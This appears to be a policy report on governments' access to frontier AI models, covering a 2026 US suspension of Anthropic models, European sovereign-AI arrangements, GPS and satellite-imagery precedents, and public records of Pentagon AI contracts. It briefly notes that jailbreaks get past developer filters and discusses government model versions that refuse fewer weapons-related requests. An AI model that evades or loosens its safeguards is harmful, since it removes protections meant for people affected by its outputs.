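Permission to buy chips is also separate from permission to use a model. The July rule made it easier to import advanced chips and servers. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered even the citizens of America's closest allies. If Commerce issued a similar order for OpenAI's models, the UAE's status under the chip rules would not obviously protect it. The UAE could lose ChatGPT, though its data centers would still have power and G42 could run other models on any machines it owned.

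The US has also asked for political loyalty. In August, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a draft US letter to 35 countries that had signed up to American-led AI initiatives. The letter warned them that they could not also join a rival Chinese framework. It is only a draft, but it would extend to many countries the choice that the UAE made in its own deal.

The newest risk is the "tremendous tax" that Trump threatened on November 20 to impose on American companies that build data centers abroad. He said he had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. He didn't say how the tax would work or which companies would pay it (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*), but he did say he would stop a planned data center in Finland. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) put the value of the region's planned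 projects at $153 billion. Trump may not follow through, but he made the threat only four months after his administration had made it easier to equip such sites in the UAE.

### Three European arrangements

European governments have tried lighter, more isolated and more local alternatives to a Gulf-style campus.

Britain's agreement with OpenAI is the lightest. Their memorandum of understanding, signed in July 2025, is voluntary and not legally binding, so Britain can't enforce it. It covers possible investment in British infrastructure, uses of AI in public services, and more sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. It does not entitle Britain to a particular model. On the scale above, it ranks below even a national subscription, because a subscriber has a contract.

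Britain's AI Security Institute got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview around the model's launch, while the public could not buy it. The UAE's deal does not promise such access. The institute got it because of its skill at testing models, and the arrangement included no campus or national subscription. The clearest case of a foreign state using a capability closed to the public arose outside any sovereign AI deal.

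In 2025 BWI, the company that runs the German armed forces' computer systems, chose a version of Google's cloud that works without any connection to Google or the internet. Google sells its Gemini models for clouds of this kind. A ministry that installs Gemini this way gets a stand-alone copy, the sixth product in the table. Google can't switch it off remotely, and officers can use it with secret files.

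The cloud and models are commercial products, so the country gets more secure use of AI, not more capable AI. Isolation also causes the same delays as on American classified networks. If the US government banned further support, the German system would keep running but fall behind, and it might become unsafe as security flaws went unrepaired. For a military user, this is much better than a sudden stop because it leaves months to arrange a replacement.

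France went furthest toward removing the American supplier. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris developer, to use the company's models on French-controlled infrastructure. A US Commerce Department order to an American developer would not affect those models. Mistral is subject to French law and courts, so the home government that could order it to cut off access is also its customer.

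This independence has limits. Mistral, like almost every Western developer, relies heavily on Nvidia chips. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) lists Mistral among the smaller AI labs, and a French officer may have to accept a weaker model than the best American one.

Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so the French armed forces could not gain exclusive use of those. Nobody else could buy a version fine-tuned on French military data, so among these arrangements it is the most likely source of a reserved capability. But a fine-tuned version of a weaker model may still do worse than a public frontier model at most tasks.

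### How governments reacted to the June suspension

The order against Anthropic became public days before the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large, rich democracies, met in Evian, France. President Emmanuel Macron, the host, called the order "strictly nationalist", but he thought it was good that American officials recognized the dangers of frontier models. He told the other leaders and the heads of the main AI companies that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt European customers and the developers themselves, according to TechCrunch's *World leaders want American AI*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, said that democracies needed unfettered access to the top models to protect critical infrastructure.

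Macron promised more funding for French AI in case international cooperation broke down, Newsday reports. He also led talks on access to American models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Under this proposal, approved countries and companies could use advanced models despite US restrictions, if they used them to strengthen defenses against rivals such as China. Trump's June executive order also uses the term "trusted partners", but for the early customers of new models. TechCrunch noted that the scheme might not help a start-up in Paris or Bangalore whose product had just stopped working.

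In Britain, Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reported concern about over-reliance on American technology. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said the suspension confirmed that depending on a few large companies was dangerous, though he had a commercial reason to say so because Cohere sells an alternative. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank without that interest, said Europe, Canada and others could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position" if cut off from advanced models.

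The suspension mostly intensified an existing policy. Earlier in June, the European Commission had announced a package of measures to support European AI. The G7 Research Group, which follows the summits, found that members intended to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation rather than choose between them.

In late June, the European Union joined Pax Silica, the State Department's effort to build a supply chain for AI among Western allies. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that France had dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy US export controls on chips. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal one.

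That refusal is probably the best evidence of what the US government is willing to give up. Washington gave up little by promising that Europe could keep its own export policy. It did not offer a guarantee of access to models, which would have limited its freedom to repeat the June order. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, later dismissed Europe's hopes for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive.

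Reiners thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger. He sees the June order as a hurried response to a reported security problem, made with the only tool officials had. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could find ways that did less damage to the country's most profitable companies. This is a good argument against expecting a deliberate cutoff, and Commerce's quick withdrawal of the order supports it. But the June order shows that Washington may cut off allies even when it has no quarrel with them, and an accidental cutoff harms a hospital or ministry as much as a deliberate one.

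The seventh product in the table, a model with published weights, gives a government the most control and is the easiest to get, because any government can download one without a deal or anyone's permission. Reiners expects this to make the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi tempting to Europeans, since he considers them comparable to American models and much cheaper to run. No one could remotely switch off a copy on a European server. But a government would depend on China's developers for later versions, which they could stop publishing, and it would have to satisfy itself that the training had not left hidden flaws.

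For now, most governments are combining several suppliers. The EU and Canada are preparing a partnership to strengthen their bargaining position and look for alternatives to American AI, according to Reiners. A ministry could use the best American model for everyday work and keep a downloaded model on its own machines as a backup. The backup would not match frontier models, but it would keep essential services running during an interruption like the 18-day one in June.

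## What happened when GPS and satellite images had a government-only grade?

Governments that worry about losing access to American AI have seen the US restrict other technologies before. During the 1990s the Pentagon gave civilians worldwide a GPS signal about five times less accurate than its own. From 1994 the US government encouraged companies to sell satellite images but limited their detail. It ended the GPS restriction in May 2000 and had lifted almost all the limits on image detail by 2023. The armed forces kept other advantages in both fields, and in 2026 the government got a satellite company to withhold images of an entire war zone.

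### How the Pentagon made GPS less accurate

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time radio signals take to reach it from several satellites. A signal travels about 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so if a satellite's clock is wrong by 100 billionths of a second, the receiver gets its distance from that satellite wrong by about 30 meters.

The Pentagon introduced such errors on purpose, under a policy called Selective Availability. It made the satellites' clocks run slightly unevenly and could also make them broadcast false orbit data. Military receivers used secret keys to remove both errors. According to *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, the official accuracy was within 100 meters 95% of the time for civilians and within 21 meters for the military. Without the added errors, the official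 estimate for the civilian signal was around 30 meters, though tests shortly before the report had shown 5 to 10 meters.

The Pentagon added errors to the civilian GPS signal to stop enemies from aiming weapons precisely with an American system. But according to the National Research Council, it reduced those errors to a very low level during the Gulf War and the early occupation of Haiti because its own forces did not have enough military receivers. It therefore gave up most of its advantage in two operations where the policy might have mattered.

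### How civilians corrected the error

Civilians could remove most of the error with differential GPS, which uses a reference station, a receiver whose exact position is already known. The station calculates its true distance to each satellite and compares it with the distance the signal implies. If a satellite seems 40 meters too far away, the station broadcasts that figure by radio, and a nearby ship subtracts 40 meters from its own measurement. This works because two receivers close together pick up almost the same error. Corrections for false orbit data became less accurate farther from the station, but larger networks solved this by calculating corrections for each satellite's orbit.

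By 1995, commercial and government networks that corrected GPS signals offered accuracy of close to 1 meter in the United States and most other populated areas. The US Coast Guard opened its own network in early 1996. Nextgov's *DGPS sets new course in navigation* (1996) reported that its 47 sites would give ships an accuracy of 10 meters or better. Ships approaching a harbor needed 8 to 20 meters, according to the Coast Guard, and neither the civilian nor the standard military service guaranteed that. The Coast Guard was thus paying to correct errors that another part of the government was adding to the civilian signal, and the corrected public signal was more accurate than the standard military one.

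The Pentagon argued that its policy was still useful despite differential GPS, because an enemy would find the ordinary signal much easier to use, and American forces could find and destroy the reference stations or jam their broadcasts. The council replied that anyone able to build GPS-guided weapons could also run a station, which was small, cheap and quick to install. Its broadcasts could be short and weak enough to be hard to detect. For an enemy who only wanted to terrorize a city, 100-meter accuracy would be enough.

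Russia's rival system, GLONASS, was nearly complete and had no deliberate errors. The council recommended turning Selective Availability off at once and deactivating it after three years. It thought the military should jam the civilian signal locally in a war, which would also stop an enemy from using differential corrections.

### Why Clinton ended the policy

The Pentagon kept the errors for another five years. President Clinton had promised in 1996 to remove them by 2006, and he did so on May 2, 2000. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) cited the benefits to transport safety, science and business, as well as threat assessments that found the change would have minimal impact on national security.

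The timing depended on a military test. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, told reporters in the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000) that the Pentagon would not give up the policy until it could deny GPS to an enemy in a limited area. The Pentagon finished the decisive test shortly before February 2000, when the joint staff recommended the change. Money would not explain the method, but he said that jamming GPS in the Balkans, for example, would not affect someone in Berlin or Athens.

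Officials gave less weight to competition. James Baker, who ran NOAA, the government's ocean and weather agency, told the same briefing that foreign navigation systems were "not really a driver". But he acknowledged strong interest from American industry, in a market worth billions of dollars that was doubling every two or three years.

Differential GPS had made the policy fairly easy to get around by 1995, but that alone did not end it. The dates suggest that workarounds and civilian demand gave the government good reasons to stop, and that local jamming let it do so without leaving the signal open to enemies in a war.

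Baker expected civilian accuracy to improve from 100 meters to between 10 and 20. The improvement appeared within a minute or two at stations from Antarctica to Kenya. The government's *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares a full day of readings before the change with a full day after it at a station in Erlanger, Kentucky. On May 1, 95% of the readings fell within 45.0 meters, and on May 3, 95% fell within 6.3 meters. This reduced the area in which a user might be to about a fiftieth of its previous size. The station had a better receiver than most people could afford, so ordinary users probably saw larger errors on both days. Today a smartphone is typically accurate to within 4.9 meters under open sky, according to the government's page *GPS Accuracy*.

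For a while, the government could in principle have brought the errors back. According to its page *Selective Availability*, it made the change permanent in 2007 by deciding to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature that caused the errors.

### What the military kept

Accuracy is no longer the military's main advantage in GPS. The government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) explained that civilian receivers should in theory match military ones under normal conditions. Civilians who use correction networks can now get more accurate positions than the standard military service provides.

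The armed forces kept encrypted signals, as the council had advised. Encryption makes it hard for an enemy to fool a receiver with a false signal. It also lets American forces jam the civilian signal in a war zone while their own receivers use another frequency. Surveyors partly worked around the encryption by using receivers that measure the encrypted signal without decoding it and combine it with the civilian one to improve accuracy.

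A newer military signal, M-code, resists jamming and imitation better. But many forces still cannot use it, according to Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code's tunnel* (2026). Development began in 1999, the first satellite able to broadcast the signal was launched in 2005, and the Pentagon hoped to start using it across the services in 2009. By July 2026 the Army had fielded nearly 4,000 receivers, but the armed forces may need up to a million. Tests of the equipment for ships and aircraft were due to finish in fiscal 2027. Later satellites will also be able to concentrate a stronger M-code signal on one region, according to the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

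### Limits on what satellite companies could sell

One measure of a satellite image's quality is the width of ground that each pixel covers. A car is about two pixels long and one wide with 2-meter pixels, about nine by four with 0.5-meter pixels, and about eighteen by seven with 0.25-meter pixels.

The US government had used very detailed satellite images for decades before it encouraged companies to sell their own. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1994) set out the terms. The Commerce Department would look favorably on satellites whose images were no better than what the world market already offered or would soon offer. Companies had to keep a record of what they had photographed in the past year, let officials see it, and notify the government before making major deals with new foreign customers. The department could also order a company to stop taking or distributing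 certain images when national security or foreign policy required it, a power known in the industry as shutter control.

The White House said publicly that the government's own satellites had "very high resolution", but it gave no figures. The public therefore knew that better images existed, but not how much better they were.

Licenses also limited the detail in commercial satellite images. The first licenses, in the 1990s, were for satellites whose images had pixels 1 meter or more across on the ground, and later licenses allowed 0.5 meters. Spatial Source's *US relaxes limit on satellite resolution* (2014) attributes the 0.5-meter limit to privacy and security concerns.

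By 2014, two of the five satellites run by DigitalGlobe, the leading American company, could take pictures with pixels smaller than 0.5 meters. The company could sell the sharpest images only to intelligence agencies (Clark, *DigitalGlobe cleared to sell sharpest images to all buyers*, 2014), so the same satellite produced one grade for the government and another for everyone else. DigitalGlobe asked for the restriction to be eased in May 2013, and it was in June 2014. The company could sell the best images from its existing satellites immediately, and images with 0.25-meter pixels starting six months after its next satellite, WorldView-3, began operating (Via Satellite, *US Department of Commerce Eases Restrictions for DigitalGlobe Imagery Offering*, 2014). Going from 0.5 to 0.25 meters gives four times as many pixels for the same area. The company expected demand from oil and mining firms,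 city planners and disaster relief teams.

### Why images of Israel had their own limit

In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which bars American companies from selling satellite images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from commercial sources elsewhere. The amendment covers no other country. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out to NPR (2023) that even images of the United States are not restricted in this way.

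From 1998 the limit was 2 meters, according to Brothers (2020), and it applied to every type of sensor. Officials were slow to relax it because they required more than proof that a sharper foreign image existed. In a 2018 review, the Department of Commerce kept the limit because it found that such images were not "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities" from foreign sellers.

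In July 2020 the department found that images with 0.4-meter pixels were readily available abroad and changed the limit to match, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*. American companies could then sell images with 25 times as many pixels for the same area. Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* reported that the amendment still applied in October 2023, two months after NOAA lifted the other limits on detail. A rule tied to foreign supply can therefore last a long time if officials are strict about what counts as supply.

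### How foreign satellites changed the rules

NOAA, which licenses private satellites for the Commerce Department, applied a similar idea to the whole industry. Its *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sorts satellites into three tiers according to who else can produce the same data.

| Tier | Who else offers comparable data | Limits on the US company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sellers outside US control | Only what the law requires, with no shutter control |
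| 2 | Other US companies only | Shutter control still applies |
| 3 | Nobody | Shutter control, plus possible temporary conditions |

The temporary conditions in Tier 3 last one year, and officials can extend them twice, for a year each time. After that, only the secretary of defense or of state can ask for more time. The conditions are meant to give the government time to adapt its operations, for example by changing how it hides equipment from a new type of sensor. A satellite can move to a lower tier as soon as a foreign competitor catches up.

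NOAA cited the growth of foreign competition. In 2006 there were roughly 29 foreign imaging systems. By 2020 operators outside the United States had launched or planned more than 250 others, and over 40 foreign countries had imaging satellites. American licenses stopped companies from selling radar images more detailed than 0.5 meters, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 meters. NOAA reasoned that if it relaxed the limit only after foreign companies had passed it, American companies could at best match them. It also thought its restrictions might have encouraged foreign competition, because some operators had set up abroad to avoid them.

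Officials had also negotiated the old conditions in private, and only the government and existing license holders knew what they were until a new license included them.

### Buying the images, or asking companies to withhold them

A government can also reserve images that companies are free to sell. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all images of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. The agency paid the satellite's owner, Space Imaging, about $1.9 million for the first month and renewed the deal for a second. Officials could have used shutter control instead, but the purchase did not require them to declare a threat to national security, and it gave news organizations less to challenge in court. The government's own satellites were better than Ikonos, so the deal's main effect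 was to keep the pictures from everyone else. It was cheap because only one company sold images that sharp.

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 led to a broader restriction. In March the American company Planet Labs began delaying its images of the Middle East by 14 days. On April 4 it told customers it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, going back to March 9. It said the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same (Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, 2026). Its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, said the government had not contacted it, but Vantor had already restricted who could request images of areas where American and allied forces were operating (Free Press Journal's *Eyes in the Sky Go Dark*).

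KeepTrack (2026) stresses that the government made a request and did not issue an order. The 2020 rules may partly explain why. If foreign companies sell images comparable to Planet's, its satellites could be in Tier 1, where shutter control does not apply. By asking informally, the government also avoids issuing an order that someone could challenge. Companies that sell to the Pentagon have a strong reason to agree to such requests.

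In early July Planet was restoring its images of the region, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But later that month the European Union agreed to a US request to delay images of the Gulf from its Copernicus satellites by 24 hours, Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026) reported. The US government had to ask because it could not license European satellites. In November Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) described a New York Times report of new pressure on companies to withhold detailed images. In early December NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that officials and members of Congress feared Iran was using commercial images to aim accurately at American bases.

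That fear is reasonable, but little public evidence supports the spring restriction. The Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. By September, Iran also had Russian satellite images, according to SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026). Journalists had fewer alternatives, because Iran had blocked most Western media and cut off communications, and Gulf governments were detaining people over images of drone attacks. The same image can help an enemy aim and show the public what a strike destroyed, so a restriction meant for the enemy may mostly keep information from the public.

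### What wore the limits down

| Restriction | What the public got | The better grade | What weakened it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS accuracy, until 2000 | 100 m | 21 m, for the military | Differential GPS, civilian demand, local jamming | Encrypted signals that resist interference |
| US optical images, until 2014 | 0.5 m pixels | Sharper images, for intelligence agencies | Commercial demand, later foreign supply | The government's own satellites |
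| US images of Israel | 2 m pixels until 2020 | Sharper foreign images | Foreign supply | A limit of 0.4 m, still in force in 2023 |
| US radar images, as of 2020 | 0.5 m | 0.24 m, from foreign sellers | Foreign supply | Temporary limits on new capabilities |

Foreign supply did the most to weaken the limits on images, because restrictions on American companies could not stop foreign companies from selling better ones. GPS had a foreign competitor too, but users could correct the American signal with reference stations more easily than they could replace it. Missing detail in an image is much harder to restore.

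Civilian demand had a slow effect in both cases, by giving companies a reason to lobby and making officials more receptive. The government's lasting advantages were in capabilities that had few civilian customers, such as resistance to jamming, or that it built and operated itself.

### How well does AI fit the pattern?

The closest parallel is the pairing of Mythos and Fable. As with GPS and DigitalGlobe's satellites, approved clients and the public use the same underlying system, but part of what it can do is deliberately withheld from the public. Users can get around this kind of restriction. Differential GPS stations corrected an error that the Pentagon had added, and jailbreaks get past filters that a developer has added. But these workarounds can't supply an ability that the public version never had, such as knowledge that only another model learned from classified files.

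Foreign supply could undermine a restriction on AI much faster than one on satellites. A rival satellite takes years to build and launch, while a developer can publish a model's weights in a day. Measured leads in AI have lasted months, compared with 22 years for the 2-meter limit on satellite images of Israel. The 2025 controls on model weights also borrowed the principle behind NOAA's tiers by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one.

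Once GPS let civilians find their position to within a few meters, most of them had what they needed, and better military accuracy would have made little difference to them. But each new AI model can do things the last one couldn't, so a client that always gets the next model early can stay ahead even if the public catches up with every model.

The Pentagon released the better GPS signal to everyone only when it could stop misuse by jamming the signal locally. Anthropic's filters played a partly similar role in the release of Fable 5. Nobody can impose filters on a model whose weights are already public, so officials may be more reluctant to see a dangerous capability released that way.

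The comparison with AI is weakest on what the public knew. The Pentagon published the accuracy of both the military and civilian GPS signals, and anyone with a receiver at a precisely known location could check the civilian figure. Shipping companies and receiver makers knew how much accuracy they were missing and could ask for it. The public knew less about satellite images, because the government kept the quality of its own satellites secret. But customers knew the legal limit on the resolution of commercial images and could compare pixel sizes with those of foreign sellers.

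Outsiders often have neither figure for government versions of AI models, and no single number would describe a model that is better at one dialect, refuses fewer requests about weapons and is otherwise the same. Customers can't easily demand a capability they have never heard of, so the customer demand that helped open up GPS may be missing. Trusted-access programs are closer to the GPS case. For example, Anthropic's published scores for Mythos give customers outside the program a rough idea of what they lack.

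## What can outsiders find out about government use of AI?

No published figures compare government AI models with public ones, so outsiders have to rely on contract notices, databases, lawsuits and leaks. These usually show that a deal exists, who the supplier is and how much money the government committed at the start, but rarely which model an agency runs, what staff use it for, or how it differs from the model sold to the public.

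### What each kind of record shows

| Record | What it usually shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Contract announcement | Supplier, ceiling, first commitment, purpose in a sentence | Model, network, permitted uses |
| Spending database | Money committed, later changes to value and dates | Contract terms, and some agreements entirely |
| Text of an other transaction agreement | Tasks, terms, what each side provides | Whatever the government blacks out before release |
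| Inventory of AI uses | What civilian agencies use AI for | Defense, intelligence and classified uses |
| Cloud security approval | Which service may hold which kind of data | Whether anyone uses it, and for what |
| Court filing | Detailed facts that the other side can challenge | Anything outside the dispute |
| System card | A developer's tests of a public model | Government versions |
| Congressional letter or hearing | What lawmakers want to know | Often, the answers |
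| Press leak | Uses that nobody has announced | Proof |

The Pentagon's daily contract announcements cover awards of $7.5 million or more, so OpenAI's $3.5 million agreement with U.S. Cyber Command was too small to be included. The agreement's entire public description is "AI platform training", which appears in the federal data that HigherGov copies.

Spending databases have a larger gap. For fiscal years 2021 to 2025, USAspending.gov, the official public source of spending data, lacked $77.5 billion in other transaction agreements that the Pentagon had reported to another federal site, SAM.gov. This figure comes from *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. All four frontier AI awards of 2025 were other transaction agreements.

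Unclear reporting rules created that gap without any need for classification. The 2006 law behind USAspending neither lists these agreements among the awards agencies must report nor excludes them. The White House budget office told agencies to report each agreement as the type of funding it most resembled, while the Treasury thought agencies should not report them at all.

The other site has become harder to use. According to Poulson, anyone could once search the government's main procurement database anonymously, but in late February 2026 its website began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, where they need an account to see the Cyber Command award. Pentagon data also appear about 90 days late, according to GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*. The entries aren't always reliable, either. A security researcher planted two false $1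 payments to OpenAI in federal databases to expose a weakness and reported them, but they were still there when Poulson wrote. Arkin's office found a payment to a subcontractor or similar recipient recorded as $1 quintillion.

Even complete spending data would not show whether a prototype had become an everyday tool. The Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal 2024, but GAO found that the Pentagon doesn't know how many of them led directly to production. It tracks production work under other transaction agreements but not under the standard contracts that often follow a prototype.

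Federal inventories of AI uses contain almost nothing about the armed forces. A 2020 executive order requires civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year, but it does not cover defense and intelligence agencies, classified uses or AI in national security systems. Civilian agencies can be secretive too. Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the Trump administration, took the housing and state departments to court after they did not answer its requests for information about generative AI (Democracy Forward's *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used*).

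A cloud security approval shows that a service is allowed to handle data at a certain classification level, such as Secret. The public learned the name Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 from Amazon's announcement of one such service. But an approval does not show how many people use the service, or whether they work in a travel office or a military targeting cell.

Court filings have been the best source so far, but they only appear when there is a dispute. Google and xAI reached terms with the Pentagon, and no ruling equivalent to Judge Rita Lin's on Claude Gov exists for either company.

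A system card is a developer's public account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. No supplier appears to have published one for a government version.

Letters from Congress mostly show what lawmakers have not been able to learn, such as the contents of the unpublished framework for testing new models. Hearings occasionally provide more information, such as when Senator Mark Warner described what Mythos had done to classified systems.

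Leaks reveal uses that appear in no official record. Without them, the public would not know that the NSA had Mythos, or that US Central Command reportedly used Claude for "target identification" in Iran (Wall Street Journal, cited by The Intercept). The sources are often anonymous and may have their own reasons to talk, and readers can check their claims only by waiting for a second account. Terms can also stay vague. Vincent's September article on the move away from Claude refers to "military-tuned" frontier models, but no supplier has publicly explained what the tuning changed.

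### What The Intercept's lawsuit uncovered

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but not from companies. Agencies may withhold classified information and trade secrets, and Arkin testified that they have persistent trouble meeting the law's deadlines. People who want AI records often end up suing. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2024 for records on the NSA's use of AI (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024)), and Protect Democracy had to sue four federal offices for records on the testing framework.

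The Intercept's lawsuit has produced the most information about military AI. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the news site obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, though many were heavily redacted.

All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision, under which the companies and the Pentagon exchange briefings and test data. The companies may also receive the Pentagon's "plans and strategies for future AI adoption". A supplier that knows what the Pentagon wants next, and has been asked to comment on its strategy, has a commercial advantage over a start-up that learns about the next contract from a public notice.

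Some of the briefings resemble intelligence work. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon, in both classified and unclassified settings, on how America's adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on deploying AI responsibly.

Under OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, which put its models on classified networks, OpenAI engineers will work inside the military to help staff set up and use the system. It allows the company's staff to go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region. OpenAI had already said publicly that it would send engineers with security clearances, but not how close to operations they might work. The amendment permits OpenAI to send them but does not show that any have gone.

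The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the same amendment. It cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality for its redactions elsewhere in the contracts. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, thinks this is the first explicit account of how closely the developers and the Pentagon work together, and that it casts doubt on the limits companies say they have placed on military use. Her first claim seems right, but the second goes beyond what the documents show, since a company can brief officials and lend them engineers while still refusing certain work. The redacted pages would settle whether those limits hold.

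The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, but its findings are based on government documents. Those documents are not always reliable. The Pentagon now says the one containing the disputed "minimal refusal rates" clause was a draft it released by mistake. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their contracts.

### Following one agreement through the records

More is public about OpenAI's Pentagon agreement than about most such agreements. The first public record was the contract notice of June 16, 2025, which gave the contract's value, a completion date of July 2026 and a sentence on its purpose. It did not mention a model or a classified network.

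OpenAI's own announcement added a few examples. The next day, an official told Breaking Defense that the prototypes would include semi-autonomous agents, going beyond the language models the Pentagon already had. From this information, a reader would reasonably have assumed that the prototypes were office software.

Eight months later, on February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a document expanding the agreement, but the public learned of it only in September, through The Intercept's lawsuit. The two sides signed the classified-network amendment on February 27, and OpenAI published extracts the next day. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that when reporters asked for more of the contract, a spokesperson sent them links to earlier statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

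The spending record shows almost none of this. HigherGov's copy, last updated on March 31, still describes a "frontier AI prototype" and doesn't mention classified use, the most important change in the agreement's history. It also lists Las Vegas as the place of performance, although the description a few lines above puts the work mainly in the Washington area.

Even with all these sources side by side, outsiders still don't know:

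- which model runs on the classified networks, and whether its weights or refusals differ from the public version's;
- which commands use it, and for what;
- what the "System Oversight" section requires, and who sees the results;
- whether OpenAI's filters have ever blocked a military request, and what happened next;
- whether unpublished clauses weaken the published limits;
- where OpenAI's engineers have worked;
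- how much the Pentagon has paid for the classified work, and under which agreement.

Secrecy is easier to defend for some of these details than for others. A list of commands and tasks could help an enemy, but the total price seems less likely to. OpenAI and the Pentagon have already made some of the limits on use public.

### Do transparency laws cover models made for national security?

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring disclosure of government AI use. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, so a model sold only to the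 Pentagon, or only to members of Project Glasswing, would count.

The report could be useful for measuring a head start, because it must include the release date. If a company gave a new model to a few "trusted partners" under the June executive order, the report would be due when those partners got it. The earlier government review probably would not require a report, since the law excludes access given mainly to evaluate a model.

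In practice the law is likely to reveal much less about a government version, for several reasons:

- Each large developer writes its own test for when a modified model needs a new report. A company could decide that a version with fewer refusals doesn't qualify.
- The report covers "generally applicable" restrictions, so it need not mention an exception for one agency.
- Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law's definition of that risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government".
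- A developer may redact whatever it must to protect national security. It has to describe what it removed and why, but only as far as the same security concern allows.
- The law gives way wherever it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. A secrecy clause that forbids a developer to acknowledge a model could therefore cancel the duty to publish.

The contract exception may be the most damaging, because the two parties with the most to hide write the contract. No public case has tested it yet.

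Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) copies California's definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk, including the carve-out for lawful federal activity, and allows the same redactions. Its exceptions cover universities and a state research consortium but not federal contracts, so a developer may find it harder to cite a Pentagon secrecy clause. But the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

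Both states also require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The reports are exempt from the states' public-records laws, and the public will get only anonymous summaries.

The EU AI Act has the narrowest reach. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever kind of organization runs them. Its separate duties for developers of general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so they don't cover a model made only for the Pentagon. But a model that is also sold to European businesses has to meet the rules for that civilian use, so Europeans may learn about the public model that a military version is based on.

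### What the developer cannot see

Incident reporting depends on the developer finding out about an incident, which may not happen on a classified network. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. More than three months later, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, what part Claude had played. He replied, "We don't know exactly how these models were used," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

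Central Command used Claude in these operations through Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the contractor Palantir. Maven drew on Claude and other AI tools to suggest targets, rank them and match weapons to them. Even if Anthropic had been able to see the prompts, it might not have learned from them which of Maven's suggestions a commander accepted or what else the commander had read.

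Poor data may have mattered more than the model. Poulson cites CNN's conclusion that the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated listing of the school as a military site was at least partly to blame. If so, Claude could have worked as intended and passed on the error, or it could have played no part in the strike. By June the Pentagon was investigating but had not publicly accepted responsibility.

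Amodei also told Bloomberg that the use did not break Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web pointed out that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used Claude. He may have been relying on the Pentagon's general practice or its assurances, but the criticism is fair because neither is evidence about a particular strike.

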